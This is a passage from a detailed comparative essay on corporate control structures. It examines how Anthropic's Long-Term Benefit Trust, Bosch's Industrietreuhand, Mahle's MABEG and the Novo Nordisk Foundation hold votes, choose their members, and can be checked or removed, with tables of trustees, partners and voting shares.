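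A majority shareholder also owes the other shareholders some loyalty. If the Industrietreuhand kept the dividend at zero for years without a business reason, the foundation could accuse it of abusing its majority. This would be hard to prove, because Bosch's founder wanted the company to keep most of its earnings. Still, the foundation could sue in its own name, whereas nobody can sue Anthropic's trustees on behalf of humanity.

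The foundation can also ask a court to dissolve the company. Shareholders with 10 percent of the capital have this right in a GmbH if the company can no longer achieve its purpose or if there is another compelling reason in its affairs. Courts treat dissolution as a last resort. The foundation depends on Bosch's dividends and would be unlikely to want to break up the company, but the right gives it some protection even though it gave up its votes.

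The family's small block of votes could matter a great deal in a serious scandal involving the Industrietreuhand. German courts allow a GmbH to expel a shareholder for a compelling reason, such as grave misconduct. The shareholders normally vote on whether to bring the case, but the accused shareholder cannot. Only the Industrietreuhand and the family have votes at Bosch, so the family alone would decide whether to bring a case against the Industrietreuhand, though the company's articles may modify this procedure. A judge would still have to agree that the reason was compelling. A shareholder also cannot vote on whether the company should sue it for damages.

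These rules concern the Industrietreuhand as a shareholder. Its individual partners answer mainly to one another, and no state authority supervises them. In a German partnership, all the partners must consent to a change in the partnership agreement unless the agreement lets a majority decide. The partners can also go to court to expel a partner for a serious breach of duty.

Robert Bosch's executors finished their work long ago, so they cannot hold the Industrietreuhand's partners to his wishes. The employee representatives on the supervisory board oversee Bosch's managers, including the two who are partners, but have no authority over the partnership. Christof Bosch gives the family an inside view of the partnership, but he is only one of its ten partners.

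Bosch is no more open than Anthropic about these internal rules. A GmbH must file its articles with the commercial register, where anyone can read them, but a limited partnership does not have to file its partnership agreement. So at both companies, the document that creates the votes is easier for the public to find than the one that governs the people who cast them.

### If large investors want the vote-holder gone

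The table lists whose consent the largest investors in each company would need to abolish the vote-holder if they decided it was damaging the business.

| Whose consent | Anthropic in 2023 | Anthropic after the listing | Bosch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote-holder | No | No, if 85 percent of ordinary stockholders agree; otherwise yes | Yes, unless a court expels it |
| The founders or their family | More than half of the founders' stock in a group-by-group vote | In practice, yes | Only if the change harms the family's own special rights |
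| Other investors with votes | More than half of Series A and of other voting preferred stock, or enough for 75 percent of all votes | Almost all Class A stockholders | There are none |
| The board | Three-quarters, to change the charter | A majority, if the trustees agree to withdraw | No |
| Employees | Only as stockholders | Only as stockholders | No |

In 2023, the investors would have sought the founders' support first. If the holders of most of the founders' stock and most of the stock in both investor groups supported the plan, the trustees could not stop it. The board was not a major obstacle, because the Trust had not yet elected a director. If the founders refused, the investors would have needed 75 percent of all the general votes, which they could not reach if the founders held more than a quarter.

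After the listing, Amazon and Google are the obvious investors to lead such a campaign because together they own about 28 percent of the company. Their Class N shares have no general vote, so they would have to persuade shareholders who can vote. The founders own at least 14 percent of the Class A shares, which leaves at most 86 percent for everyone else. If the 85 percent rule counts only Class A, the campaign would fail if the founders opposed it and holders of slightly more than 1 percent of the Class A shares did not vote. If the rule also counts the Class F share, the founders can block the campaign by themselves.

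The founders will become easier to outvote as they give away their shares. Once they have given away 80 percent, they will have roughly 3 percent of Class A, and the result will depend partly on the charities and others who received the shares. But as long as the founders' Class F share exists, winning the 85 percent vote would give them the Trust's four seats. The investors would do better to wait until the founders and their Class F share are gone, then win the vote and replace a majority of the board over two annual elections.

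They could instead try to persuade the trustees to withdraw. This is by far the shortest route, because it needs the agreement of only the trustees and a majority of the directors, perhaps eight or nine people in all. Stokel-Walker calls changes to the structure "wickedly tricky" because so many parties have to agree, but this one would be fairly simple if the trustees became discouraged.

At Bosch, the large investor is the foundation, which owns more than 90 percent of the capital but has no votes, so it cannot outvote the partners. It could ask them to give up their power, call a meeting to object, or look for misconduct serious enough to convince the family and a judge. If the partners have only made poor decisions, the foundation has to wait for them to choose better successors.

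## Who chooses the trustees and partners

Anthropic's trustees and the partners in Bosch's Industrietreuhand choose their own colleagues and successors. This practice, called co-option, keeps investors from appointing their own people to the body that controls the votes. It also means that outsiders cannot vote out a bad trustee or partner, so the members need to choose carefully.

### How the Trust fills a seat

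The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect their own successors, but Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, after what Anthropic described as a year-long search and interview process. The board looked for thoughtful people of strong character who understood the risks and benefits of AI and where the technology was heading. The board answered to the founders and investors when it chose these trustees, who would later elect most of the board's members.

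Since then the trustees have filled vacancies themselves, as the boards of many American hospitals and universities do. Zinner reports that under the final prospectus, sitting trustees appoint a new one by majority vote after giving advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Each trustee serves a one-year term, which the trustees can renew any number of times.

Advance notice does not let management veto a trustee, but management may have more influence than notice alone would give it. When Ben Bernanke joined, Anthropic said that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with the company." Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy expert who joined in 2025, mentioned conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei when Anthropic announced his appointment. Such conversations can help candidates learn about the company and help executives spot conflicts of interest, but they also let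 executives argue against someone who might make their jobs harder. The trust agreement could contain further rules on selection, as loops pointed out before the listing.

One-year terms let the trustees drop a colleague who rarely turns up or who disagrees with them, without having to prove misconduct. Suppose one of four trustees wants to replace two directors over the release of a risky model, and the other three disagree. The three can wait for the dissenter's term to end and choose someone else. The short term therefore makes each trustee depend on the others for reappointment, whatever its effect on their independence from Anthropic.

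The rules on money are stricter. Trustees may not hold equity in Anthropic or share in its profits, and the company pays them only for their time and service. Anthropic set out these rules in its announcement about Bernanke but did not give the amount. A large fee could make a trustee anxious to be reappointed, though a modest one would hardly sway someone with a prominent career.

### Nine trustees in three years

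Nine people had served on the Trust by early December 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's announcements, Kahn's report on the newest trustee, and a company notice quoted under *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | September 2023 | Still serving |
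| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | September 2023 | January 2026, when her term ended |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, which supported effective altruism projects | September 2023 | January 2026, when his term ended |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | September 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
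| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety | September 2023 | April 2024, to join the US AI Safety Institute |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security; formerly at the State Department and National Security Council | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026, to become an Anthropic executive |
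| Ben Bernanke | Economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and government science adviser | October 2026 | Still serving |

The Trust has not had five trustees since Matheny left in December 2023. Over the following three years, its seats were empty about a third of the time. From April 2024 to June 2025 it had only three trustees, Shah, Bahl and Robinson, and it had three again for most of the first half of 2026.

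With only three trustees, two could choose most of Anthropic's board if the trustees also elect directors by majority vote. Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees when Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings joined the board. A group that small may decide quickly, but management has fewer people to persuade, and one trustee's absence or change of mind matters more.

### Has the Trust lost its AI safety expertise?

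Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. A stronger version of this criticism is that people from national security, law and economics have replaced the original trustees, who were AI safety experts.

The table supports only part of that story. Christiano was the only trustee who mainly did technical research on AI safety, and he served for about seven months. Two of the other four came from global health. Matheny had run the American intelligence agencies' research organization before he joined RAND, so the Trust had national security experience from the start. The trustees could at most be loosely described as AI safety experts, because Robinson worked in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money and effort into preventing an AI catastrophe, and Matheny had long been interested in the subject.

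The later appointments lean toward government and the universities. Fontaine brought experience in national security, Cuéllar in law and international affairs, and Bernanke in economics. Cuéllar also had experience with AI, having helped lead California's working group on the most advanced models. He has since left, and the newest trustee is a physicist.

A stronger complaint is that the trustees never replaced Christiano with another AI safety specialist. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic said the Trust was "intended to operate" with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Shah then covered social enterprise, Fontaine national security and Bernanke public policy, while Stubbs had advised the government on defense and technology. None of the four had made a career in AI safety. Stubbs comes closest, since he uses AI tools in his research and has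 written about how to reproduce results when a model gives different answers to the same question.

Shah has defended a broader view of what trustees need to know. In a statement published by Anthropic (2026) when Cuéllar joined, Shah argued that the Trust needed people who understood how AI was reshaping economies, security and the balance of power between nations. Bernanke made a related point about himself, saying that how AI turns out will depend partly on the institutions people build around it.

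Trustees choose directors and advise executives rather than test models, so they need to be good at judging people more than code. Bernanke studied how banks make financial crises worse and then ran an independent institution during one, so he has seen confident managers misjudge their own risks. Stubbs has spent decades in large scientific collaborations and should know when evidence is weak. Trustees can also ask Anthropic for information and resources, and consult specialists.

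But Anthropic wanted the Trust mainly for extreme events. In 2023 it gave the example of making sure that its leaders carefully evaluate future models for catastrophic risks. If executives consider a new model safe enough to release while some of the company's researchers disagree, the trustees have to decide whether their directors are handling the dispute well. Without a specialist of their own, the trustees may not know which test results to ask for or which outside expert to believe.

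The directors do not fill this gap. The three the Trust had elected by October came from Netflix, Novartis, and a career in corporate finance and government. One trustee with a background in AI research would be enough, since that person could brief the others, and one seat is still open.

### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

On August 4, 2026, Anthropic named Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, according to Dastin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. He had been a trustee for six and a half months, and Anthropic said he had stepped down from the Trust to join the company. He now leads its policy work and government relations.

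The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* describes Anthropic's badly strained relationship with the American government, including a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over exports. Cuéllar, a former judge who had worked for three presidential administrations, was an obvious person to hire. The same experience had made him attractive as a trustee, so the company and the Trust will probably compete for the same people again.

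The move complied with the rule against trustees having a financial stake, because he left before taking the job. But the rule covers only what trustees own and earn while they serve. A trustee can still hope for a job afterward, which is a reason to stay on good terms with the executives.

There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. Trustees do not hire executives, so he could not have voted himself the job as Joseph Danzansky did with his special share at Giant Food. But Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan joined the board while Cuéllar was one of three trustees. Bernanke became a trustee in July, weeks before Cuéllar left, so Cuéllar, a future Anthropic executive, may have helped choose one of the people who check on the company's executives.

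Anthropic did not say in its announcement when the company first discussed the job with him, or whether he then stepped back from the Trust's decisions. Both points matter a great deal, and addressing them would have taken little effort and removed the most obvious reason for suspicion.

Cuéllar now reports to Daniela Amodei, according to The Next Web. KSL reported in October that she also sits on the nominating committee, so she will learn in advance who is to take his old seat. Her committee role gives her no vote on the successor, but it shows how close the Trust and management have become in places.

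A cooling-off period would deal with most of the problem. If trustees had to wait two years before working for Anthropic, they would have much less reason to please its executives. Anthropic mentioned no such rule when it hired Cuéllar. But some good candidates might refuse to become trustees under such a rule, particularly younger ones who work on AI and might want a job at one of the few leading companies. This would make it harder for the Trust to fill its seats, which it already struggles to do, but a trustee leaving for Anthropic after six months also harms the Trust.

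His departure was also only one of five. Matheny gave up his seat to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's work, and Christiano left for a government post. The record shows that trustees can treat the Trust as a route into Anthropic, but not that they generally do.

### The ten partners at Bosch

The Industrietreuhand has two general partners, who manage the partnership, and eight limited partners. Bosch published a full list when it changed its leadership in January 2022 and has since announced changes to one of the ten places. If nobody else has left, these have been the partners since April 2026.

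| Partner | Connection or background | Partner since |
|---|---|---|
| Stefan Asenkerschbaumer (general) | Joined Bosch in 1987; finance chief and deputy chairman of its board of management until the end of 2021 | 2018 |
| Eberhard Veit (general) | Former head of Festo, an automation company | 2019 |
| Christof Bosch | Grandson of the founder; represents the family | Before 2022 |
| Stefan Hartung | Chairman of Bosch's board of management | 2022 |
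| Christian Fischer | Deputy chairman of Bosch's board of management | 2022 |
| Elgar Fleisch | Professor of information and technology management in Zurich and St. Gallen | Before 2022 |
| Lino Guzzella | Former president of the university ETH Zurich | Before 2022 |
| Michael Kaschke | Former head of Carl Zeiss, an optics company | 2022 |
| Peter Spuhler | Principal owner of Stadler Rail, a Swiss train manufacturer | Before 2022 |
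| Alexander Birken | Chair of the supervisory board of the Otto Group, a retailer | 2026 |

Only three of the Industrietreuhand's ten partners are current or former Bosch executives. One represents the family, and the other six made their careers elsewhere.

Still, the trust's leaders have usually known Bosch well. Until the end of 2021, both general partners were former members of Bosch's board of management. Franz Fehrenbach had spent nearly 47 years with the company and Wolfgang Malchow more than 40. Veit, who succeeded Malchow, came from another company but had already been a partner for almost three years.

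Outsiders often get to know Bosch before becoming partners. Kaschke first sat on its supervisory board for more than five years, and the pollster Renate Köcher for about four. The partners could watch how they dealt with managers and prepared for meetings, which is a better test than an interview. Former executives can also stay involved. When Volkmar Denner retired as chairman of the board of management, Bosch said he would continue to attend the partnership's meetings as a guest.

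When a partner leaves, the remaining partners choose a successor, but Bosch does not explain in its announcements who proposes candidates or how large a majority a candidate needs. It calls Christof Bosch the family's representative but does not say whether the family has a right to a place among the partners or only has one by tradition.

Partners serve fixed terms of some kind. Bosch said that Köcher left in March 2025 because her term had ended, nine years after she became a partner, but it did not say how long a term lasts. There may also be an age limit, or at least a customary retirement age. Köcher was 72 when she left, and Fehrenbach and Malchow were both 71 when Bosch announced their retirement. If Asenkerschbaumer follows their example, he will step down around the end of 2027.

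Köcher's successor, Gerd Chrzanowski, served for exactly one year. He runs the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland and a growing digital business. Bosch announced that both sides had agreed, as a precaution, that he would leave at the end of March 2026 because the two groups' activities increasingly overlapped. He already ran the Schwarz Group when he joined, so the partners either misjudged how fast the overlap would grow or thought it would be acceptable. Birken replaced him on 1 April.

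### Why a general partner chairs the supervisory board

Asenkerschbaumer is both a general partner in the Industrietreuhand and chairman of Bosch's supervisory board. Fehrenbach held both positions from July 2012 until the end of 2021, so this is an established practice. Bosch does not explain the practice in its personnel announcements, but there are two possible reasons for it in German law.

General partners normally manage a limited partnership, while limited partners stay out of daily business. The shareholder side needs to rely on the chair's second vote when the board is deadlocked. If a general partner also chairs the board, the person who speaks for the main shareholder can break the tie.

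Combining the posts also helps the partners stay informed. The chair of a German supervisory board talks regularly with managers between meetings and hears early about problems such as a failing acquisition or a quarrel among executives. Asenkerschbaumer can share that knowledge with the partners when they decide on the dividend or on new board members.

The arrangement makes it harder to correct the chairman. If he supervises the managers badly, the shareholder ought to replace him, but he also leads the shareholders' meeting. The other nine partners would have to act against a colleague who knows more about the company than most of them.

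Asenkerschbaumer also had very little distance from the people he supervises. He was Bosch's finance chief on December 31, 2021, and became chairman of its supervisory board the next day. A listed German stock corporation must wait two years before putting a former manager on its supervisory board, unless shareholders with more than a quarter of the votes propose the candidate. Bosch is not a listed stock corporation, and if it were, the Industrietreuhand could use this exception. German lawmakers evidently trusted large shareholders to decide whether they wanted a former insider, but they probably had in mind shareholders with money at stake.

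German law does not allow people to supervise themselves, so Hartung and Fischer, as current managers, may not sit on the supervisory board. They can still be partners in the Industrietreuhand and take part in the discussion about who should oversee them.

### Insiders who stay and outsiders who leave

Bosch's partners have had much more time to learn the business. Asenkerschbaumer worked at Bosch for more than thirty years before he became chairman, while the five people who have left Anthropic's Trust served for about 14 months on average. A new trustee has to learn how the company trains models, what its safety commitments mean in practice, and which executives answer candidly, and several trustees had barely had time to do so when they left.

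Long experience can have drawbacks. Someone who helped build a business may find it hard to admit that it should close, and knowledge of AI can be out of date within two years. But familiarity with people and their habits stays useful longer than technical knowledge, and it is what a vote-holder needs most when deciding whether to trust a manager.

On paper, the trustees are more independent of management than the Bosch partners are. None of the trustees works for Anthropic, while two Bosch partners run the company and a third ran it until the day before he became its chairman. Capture, in which overseers come to serve the people they oversee, could happen at Bosch without bad faith, because some partners are managers themselves and the other partners have known some of the managers for years.

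Career prospects partly reverse this advantage. Asenkerschbaumer has already held one of the top jobs at Bosch and is near the end of his career, so current managers have little to offer him. Cuéllar's move shows that Anthropic can offer a trustee a great deal. Bernanke is harder to tempt because he has already led the Federal Reserve and won a Nobel Prize. This is one good argument for choosing eminent people late in their careers, even if they know less about AI.

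Bosch also handles succession better. It replaced Köcher and then Chrzanowski without a day's vacancy, and it named the successors of both general partners in 2021 well before they left. Anthropic's trustees took about eighteen months to appoint anyone after Matheny resigned. Suitable candidates may have been hard to find, since a trustee needs relevant knowledge but must have no stake in an industry where many qualified people own shares. Bosch's search is easier because its partnership is long-lived and has a wide circle of acquaintances. Yet Anthropic's trustees knew from the start that terms lasted only a year, and they could have kept a list of candidates ready.

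The two companies also want different things from their vote-holders. The Industrietreuhand exists to keep Bosch independent and successful over the long term. Managers generally want that too, so a partner's loyalty to the company is mostly an asset. The Trust is supposed to weigh the company's interests against those of everyone else. An Anthropic veteran might understand the models better than any current trustee, but would also have friends at the company and, very likely, a fortune in its shares. Anthropic was right to choose outsiders, but it has not yet found a way to keep them long enough or to give them enough technical knowledge of their own.

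### How a self-electing body can drift

Over many rounds of co-option, a majority tends to grow, even if no one breaks a rule. Suppose three of five trustees worry most about dangerous models and two worry most about economic disruption. If one of the two leaves, the three can elect someone who shares their concern, making the split four to one. If one of the three leaves instead, the remaining trustees are split two to two and must compromise on a candidate or leave the seat empty.

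A group of trustees can drift even when it has no factions. Each time a seat opened, Anthropic's trustees seem to have looked for a subject the Trust lacked expertise in, and they found an impressive person who knew it. Each appointment was reasonable on its own, but after four of them nobody on the Trust specialized in AI safety.

Shah is already the only remaining trustee whom Anthropic's board chose. He, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees when Fontaine joined. By the time the Trust appointed Bernanke, two of the three sitting trustees had been chosen by earlier trustees. This turnover has weakened the board's influence over the Trust, but it has made Shah unusually important because he is the only person who has taken part from the beginning.

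People who choose their own colleagues often choose people like themselves. Bahl was the only woman among the nine trustees, and since she left in January 2026 all the trustees have been men. The Industrietreuhand had one woman in 2022, Köcher, and the partners replaced her with one man and then another. Both groups are small, so a single appointment can change the share of women substantially. But no stockholder or member of the public can insist on a different kind of candidate.

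A few things at Bosch slow the drift. A grandson of the founder sits among the partners, and terms end even for popular partners. Robert Bosch's will also gives the partners a fairly concrete instruction to keep the company financially independent. Outsiders could see that they had departed from it if they sold control to a competitor or let the company pile up debt. The Trust's purpose is much vaguer, and trustees who disagreed completely about the dangers of AI could each sincerely believe they were serving it.

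## Two other European designs: Mahle and Novo Nordisk

In 1964, as Robert Bosch's executors were finishing their work, the brothers Hermann and Ernst Mahle set up a very similar structure at another car-parts company in Stuttgart. They had built their business on pistons, and they gave nearly all their shares to a charity and the votes to a separate body.

The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk is a more distant comparison, because a charitable foundation controls most of the votes itself and also has a large economic stake. But investors can buy Novo Nordisk's shares on the stock market, as they can Anthropic's. In late 2025 the foundation forced out most of the company's board, and Anthropic's trustees have never tried anything similar.

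### Mahle's only voter

The Mahle brothers transferred 99.9 percent of their shares to the charity and the other 0.1 percent to a company called MABEG, which also received the sole right to vote, according to MAHLE Foundation's *The foundation*. MABEG is now a registered association whose name translates as "Association for Promoting and Advising the MAHLE Group". A trade directory, MarkLines' *MAHLE GmbH*, gives the same split for the company today.

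Mahle's structure is a purer version of Bosch's because MABEG has all the votes, while the founding family at Bosch still has about 7 percent.

The foundation traces the idea to Rudolf Steiner, the founder of a spiritual movement called anthroposophy, whose lectures the brothers heard in Stuttgart in 1919. Steiner wanted to change who owned factories without nationalizing them. The brothers also had the practical aims of taking ownership out of the family succession, keeping the management stable, and paying the charity a moderate but steady dividend so that the company could invest. Bosch's executors wanted much the same. The foundation does not mention tax in this account, but the German rule that gave Bosch's charity a reason to give up its votes presumably mattered to Mahle's as well.

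MAHLE (2026) proposed a dividend of €8.0 million for 2025, the same as for each of the two previous years, although sales had fallen to €11.3 billion and the workforce had shrunk by about 8,000 since 2023. The dividend is 40 percent of the year's small net profit of €20 million, whereas Bosch paid out only 14 percent of its profit for 2024. Mahle's dividend is only about 0.5 percent of the group's equity, though, which is nearly as low as Bosch's. The charity has few other assets, since shares in affiliated companies make up 97 percent of the balance sheet in MAHLE-STIFTUNG's *Review 2025* (2026).

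Mahle's supervisory board has twenty members, and employees elect half of them, as at Bosch. MAHLE (2023) announced that the shareholders' general assembly had elected the other half, including a new member, the engineering professor Achim Kampker. Only MABEG can vote in that assembly, so it chose these members. Mahle, too, has had a former chief executive supervise his successors. Heinz Junker later chaired the supervisory board and, according to MAHLE, helped develop the group's current strategy.

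### Who joins MABEG and who could end its control

The foundation does not explain in its history how MABEG chooses its members. Under German law, an association's statutes must set rules for joining and leaving. Unless the statutes let an outsider appoint members, the association decides whom to admit, usually through a board that the existing members elect. MABEG therefore probably selects new members by co-option, as the Industrietreuhand does.

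Anyone can read an association's statutes at the court that registers it, so outsiders can learn more about MABEG's rules than about the Industrietreuhand's. An association also suits a vote-holder because, by default, nobody can sell or inherit a membership. MABEG and the Industrietreuhand's forerunner both began as GmbHs, whose shares normally pass to the owner's heirs. That is awkward for a body meant to prevent control of a company from being inherited.

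The charity has no votes, so it cannot vote to end MABEG's control. MABEG could give up some control by changing Mahle's articles of association, or its members could dissolve it. By default, dissolution requires three-quarters of the votes cast, and MABEG's property then goes to whomever its statutes name. That property includes the voting share, so the statutes may already determine who would control Mahle next.

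Misconduct by the vote-holder would be harder to deal with at Mahle than at Bosch, where the family could vote to start a case for expelling the Industrietreuhand. Mahle has no second voter, so its charity would have to go to court as a nonvoting shareholder, for instance to ask for the dissolution of the company that provides almost all its wealth.

### How 28 percent of the capital outvotes the rest

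The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk through its wholly owned holding company, Novo Holdings. The drugmaker has two classes of stock. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which do not trade. Investors can buy the B shares in Copenhagen or, through certificates, in New York. Novo Nordisk's *Notice convening Extraordinary General Meeting* (2025) gives the nominal capital as 107.5 million kroner in A shares and 339 million in B shares. An A share has ten times as many votes as a B share of the same nominal value.

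Of every 100 kroner of this capital, about 24 are A shares and 76 are B shares. If each krone of B shares has one vote, the B shares have 76 votes and the A shares have 240, or 76 percent of the total. Novo Holdings also owns some B shares, which raised its total to 28.05 percent of the capital and 77.28 percent of the votes in November 2024, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*.

Because each A share carries ten votes, Novo Holdings could keep a majority with A shares worth little more than 9 percent of the capital. But it isn't free to sell down to that level. Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model* says that the foundation's articles forbid it to dispose of the A shares and require it to keep a controlling interest in the company.

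Both classes receive the same dividend. Novo Nordisk (2026) set it at 11.70 kroner per share for 2025, so Novo Holdings was due about 14.7 billion kroner. The Industrietreuhand earns a trivial sum from its share, and Anthropic's Trust earns nothing.

Foundations control several other large Danish companies in this way. Carlsbergfondet, the foundation behind the Carlsberg brewery, calls this arrangement the hybrid model and names the foundations behind Lundbeck and A.P. Møller, the shipping group, as other examples.

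| | Bosch | Mahle | Novo Nordisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the votes | The Industrietreuhand, a partnership | MABEG, an association | The Novo Nordisk Foundation, through Novo Holdings |
| Share of votes | About 93% | 100% | About 77% |
| Share of capital | 0.01% | 0.1% | About 28% |
| The charity's role | Owns about 94% of the capital, without votes | Owns 99.9% of the capital, without votes | Controls the company itself |
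| Other voters | The founder's family | None | Public investors |
| State supervisor of the controlling body | None | None | The Danish Business Authority |

At both Mahle and Bosch, a tiny stake carries voting rights and a charity has no votes. Only Bosch has left a block of votes with the founder's family. Neither German company has outside investors to satisfy.

Those investors' one real power at Novo Nordisk is over amendments to its articles. Most resolutions, including the election of directors, need a simple majority of votes, but an amendment generally needs two-thirds of both the votes cast and the capital represented at the meeting, according to *Corporate governance*, a section of the company's annual report. The foundation can therefore choose the board alone, but with 28 percent of the capital it normally cannot amend the articles alone. At Bosch, the Industrietreuhand can amend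 the articles alone but elects only half of the supervisory board.

### The foundation's supervisor

Danish law treats a foundation that runs or controls a business as a special kind of legal person. The statute, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, requires the founder to give up the assets irrevocably and the foundation's management to be independent of the founder. Nobody outside the foundation may own its assets. The foundation has no shareholders who could replace its board, so the law has a state agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervise it.

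The agency has some strong powers. A government bill of February 2026, Erhvervsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), lists the grounds on which it can remove a member of a foundation's board, including unworthy conduct, long illness and proven unsuitability. The bill would still require the agency's permission for changes to a foundation's charter, even where the charter lets the board amend it. To change the foundation's purpose, the board would have to show that the existing one had become unsuitable or very hard to follow.

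This makes it difficult for a foundation to give up control. Novo Nordisk's controlling owner would need the state's permission to drop the rule that it must keep control. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, can withdraw with the agreement of the board, and they elect a majority of its members.

In April 2024, the Danish government asked the foundation to help pay for a plan to restore nature and biodiversity, an unusual request for a foundation that mainly supports medicine and science. In June, the foundation's lawyers asked the agency that supervises it either to confirm that the foundation could take part or to consent to an extraordinary step (Plesner, *Anmodning om Erhvervsstyrelsens bekræftelse eller samtykke til ekstraordinær disposition*, 2024). After press coverage that autumn, the foundation sent the agency an account of how its board had reached the decision, starting with a briefing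 from the chair in May (Novo Nordisk Fonden, 2024).

The agency checks whether a foundation obeys the law and its own charter, not whether it has chosen good directors for a drug company. One of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's stated purposes is to provide a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's business, so replacing the company's board was less legally questionable than paying for forests and wetlands.

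### The 2025 dispute

Novo Nordisk had become Europe's most valuable company because of its weight-loss drug Wegovy, but its American rival Eli Lilly then took much of the market. By early November 2025, Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen 51 percent since the start of the year, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025).

The foundation had begun to intervene in May, when the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016, joined its board as an observer at the same time. He was to become an ordinary director in 2026, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. Over the summer he pressed the company to choose a new chief executive faster,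 Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) reports in *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair*, and the job went to Mike Doustdar.

The company's board and the foundation's board then disagreed over who should oversee Doustdar. The company's chair, Helge Lund, wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise preserve continuity, while the foundation wanted a much bigger change. On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that Lund and six other directors would not stand for election at an extraordinary shareholder meeting on November 14. Lund said the board had taken into account the foundation's majority of the votes.

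The foundation had therefore prevailed more than three weeks before the vote. Of the eight shareholder-elected directors, only Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, stayed. Four employee representatives also kept their seats.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) argued that the market was moving too fast for it to wait until the annual meeting in March. It proposed Sørensen as chair for two to three years to support the new management and find a permanent successor. Sørensen had criticized the old board for reacting too slowly to the company's decline in the United States. The departing directors could point to a 129 percent rise in net sales since 2020, according to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026). Most of that growth came before the slump, so it doesn't contradict Sørensen's criticism.

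Other shareholders objected mainly to Sørensen chairing both the foundation and the company, which no one had done before. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained on every candidate without giving a reason. The California teachers' pension fund planned to vote against the changes, according to Mint's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025). At Bosch, a general partner of the Industrietreuhand routinely chairs the supervisory board, but Bosch has no pension funds among its shareholders who could object.

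The protest could not change the result. The Norwegian fund owned 1.79 percent of Novo Nordisk, but because it held B shares, it had about 0.6 percent of the votes. If every shareholder except the foundation had voted against Sørensen, he would still have won with 77 percent of the votes.

The foundation had proposed five candidates, including Mikael Dolsten, Pfizer's former head of research. The night before the meeting, the company announced that Dolsten had withdrawn for personal reasons unrelated to the company or the foundation (Novo Nordisk, *Candidate for the Board of Directors will not seek election*, 2025). The foundation did not name a substitute, and shareholders elected the other four. Only two of the five shareholder-elected directors then counted as independent, below the company's target of half. Sørensen promised at the meeting to attend to the interests of all shareholders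 (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

### What has happened since

Novo Nordisk's board regained some of its independence at the annual meeting in March 2026. The company had planned to restore an independent majority among the shareholder-elected directors at that meeting. Shareholders re-elected Sørensen and added three directors, Helena Saxon, Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira. The company also invited Poul Weihrauch to be an observer and intends to nominate him to the board in 2027.

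Doustdar has cut Novo Nordisk's workforce from about 78,500 people at the time of the November vote to 68,800 by the following March. BioSpace describes his style as much more aggressive and cites an unsolicited bid for the obesity-drug company Metsera. It also reports that Novo Holdings' assets fell by 34 percent in 2025, so the company's bad year caused the foundation a large loss.

Results have improved somewhat, and the company raised its 2026 forecast with its third-quarter figures, according to Quartr's list of company events. So far, this is weak evidence of how well the new board is doing, because Doustdar took over before the directors changed and a drug company's sales depend on research that began many years earlier.

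Executive turnover has continued. The company's departing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, will become head of the Lundbeck Foundation on January 1, 2027, as B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026) reported in November. Danish foundations can evidently recruit from companies that other foundations control. Anthropic's Trust has no comparable pool of people who already understand this kind of ownership.

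### What the Trust would need to do the same

The foundation's most obvious advantage was that its votes could decide every seat that shareholders fill, so the old directors could see that resistance was pointless. The Trust can also remove directors, probably faster, since it needs no shareholder meeting. But it can be sure of replacing only three of Anthropic's seven directors, and those three would be outvoted if the fourth Class T director sided with the founders' three.

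The foundation also knew what was going on inside the company because Kutay had been on the board since 2017 and Sørensen had been a board observer for about five months before the break. Anthropic's trustees have no seat on its board and learn much of what they know from the directors they elected. This may be enough when those directors are worried too. If the trustees have lost confidence in the directors, they have to rely on the company or on outsiders to learn what the directors have missed.

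A controlling body also needs replacement directors ready. The foundation presented five candidates on the day the dispute became public, and losing one of them still left the new board short of independent members. The Trust has apparently not filled the single seat that Jay Kreps left in May 2026. If the Trustees wanted to replace three directors at once, they would need to recruit successors quietly in advance, or the founders' directors would hold a majority during the search.

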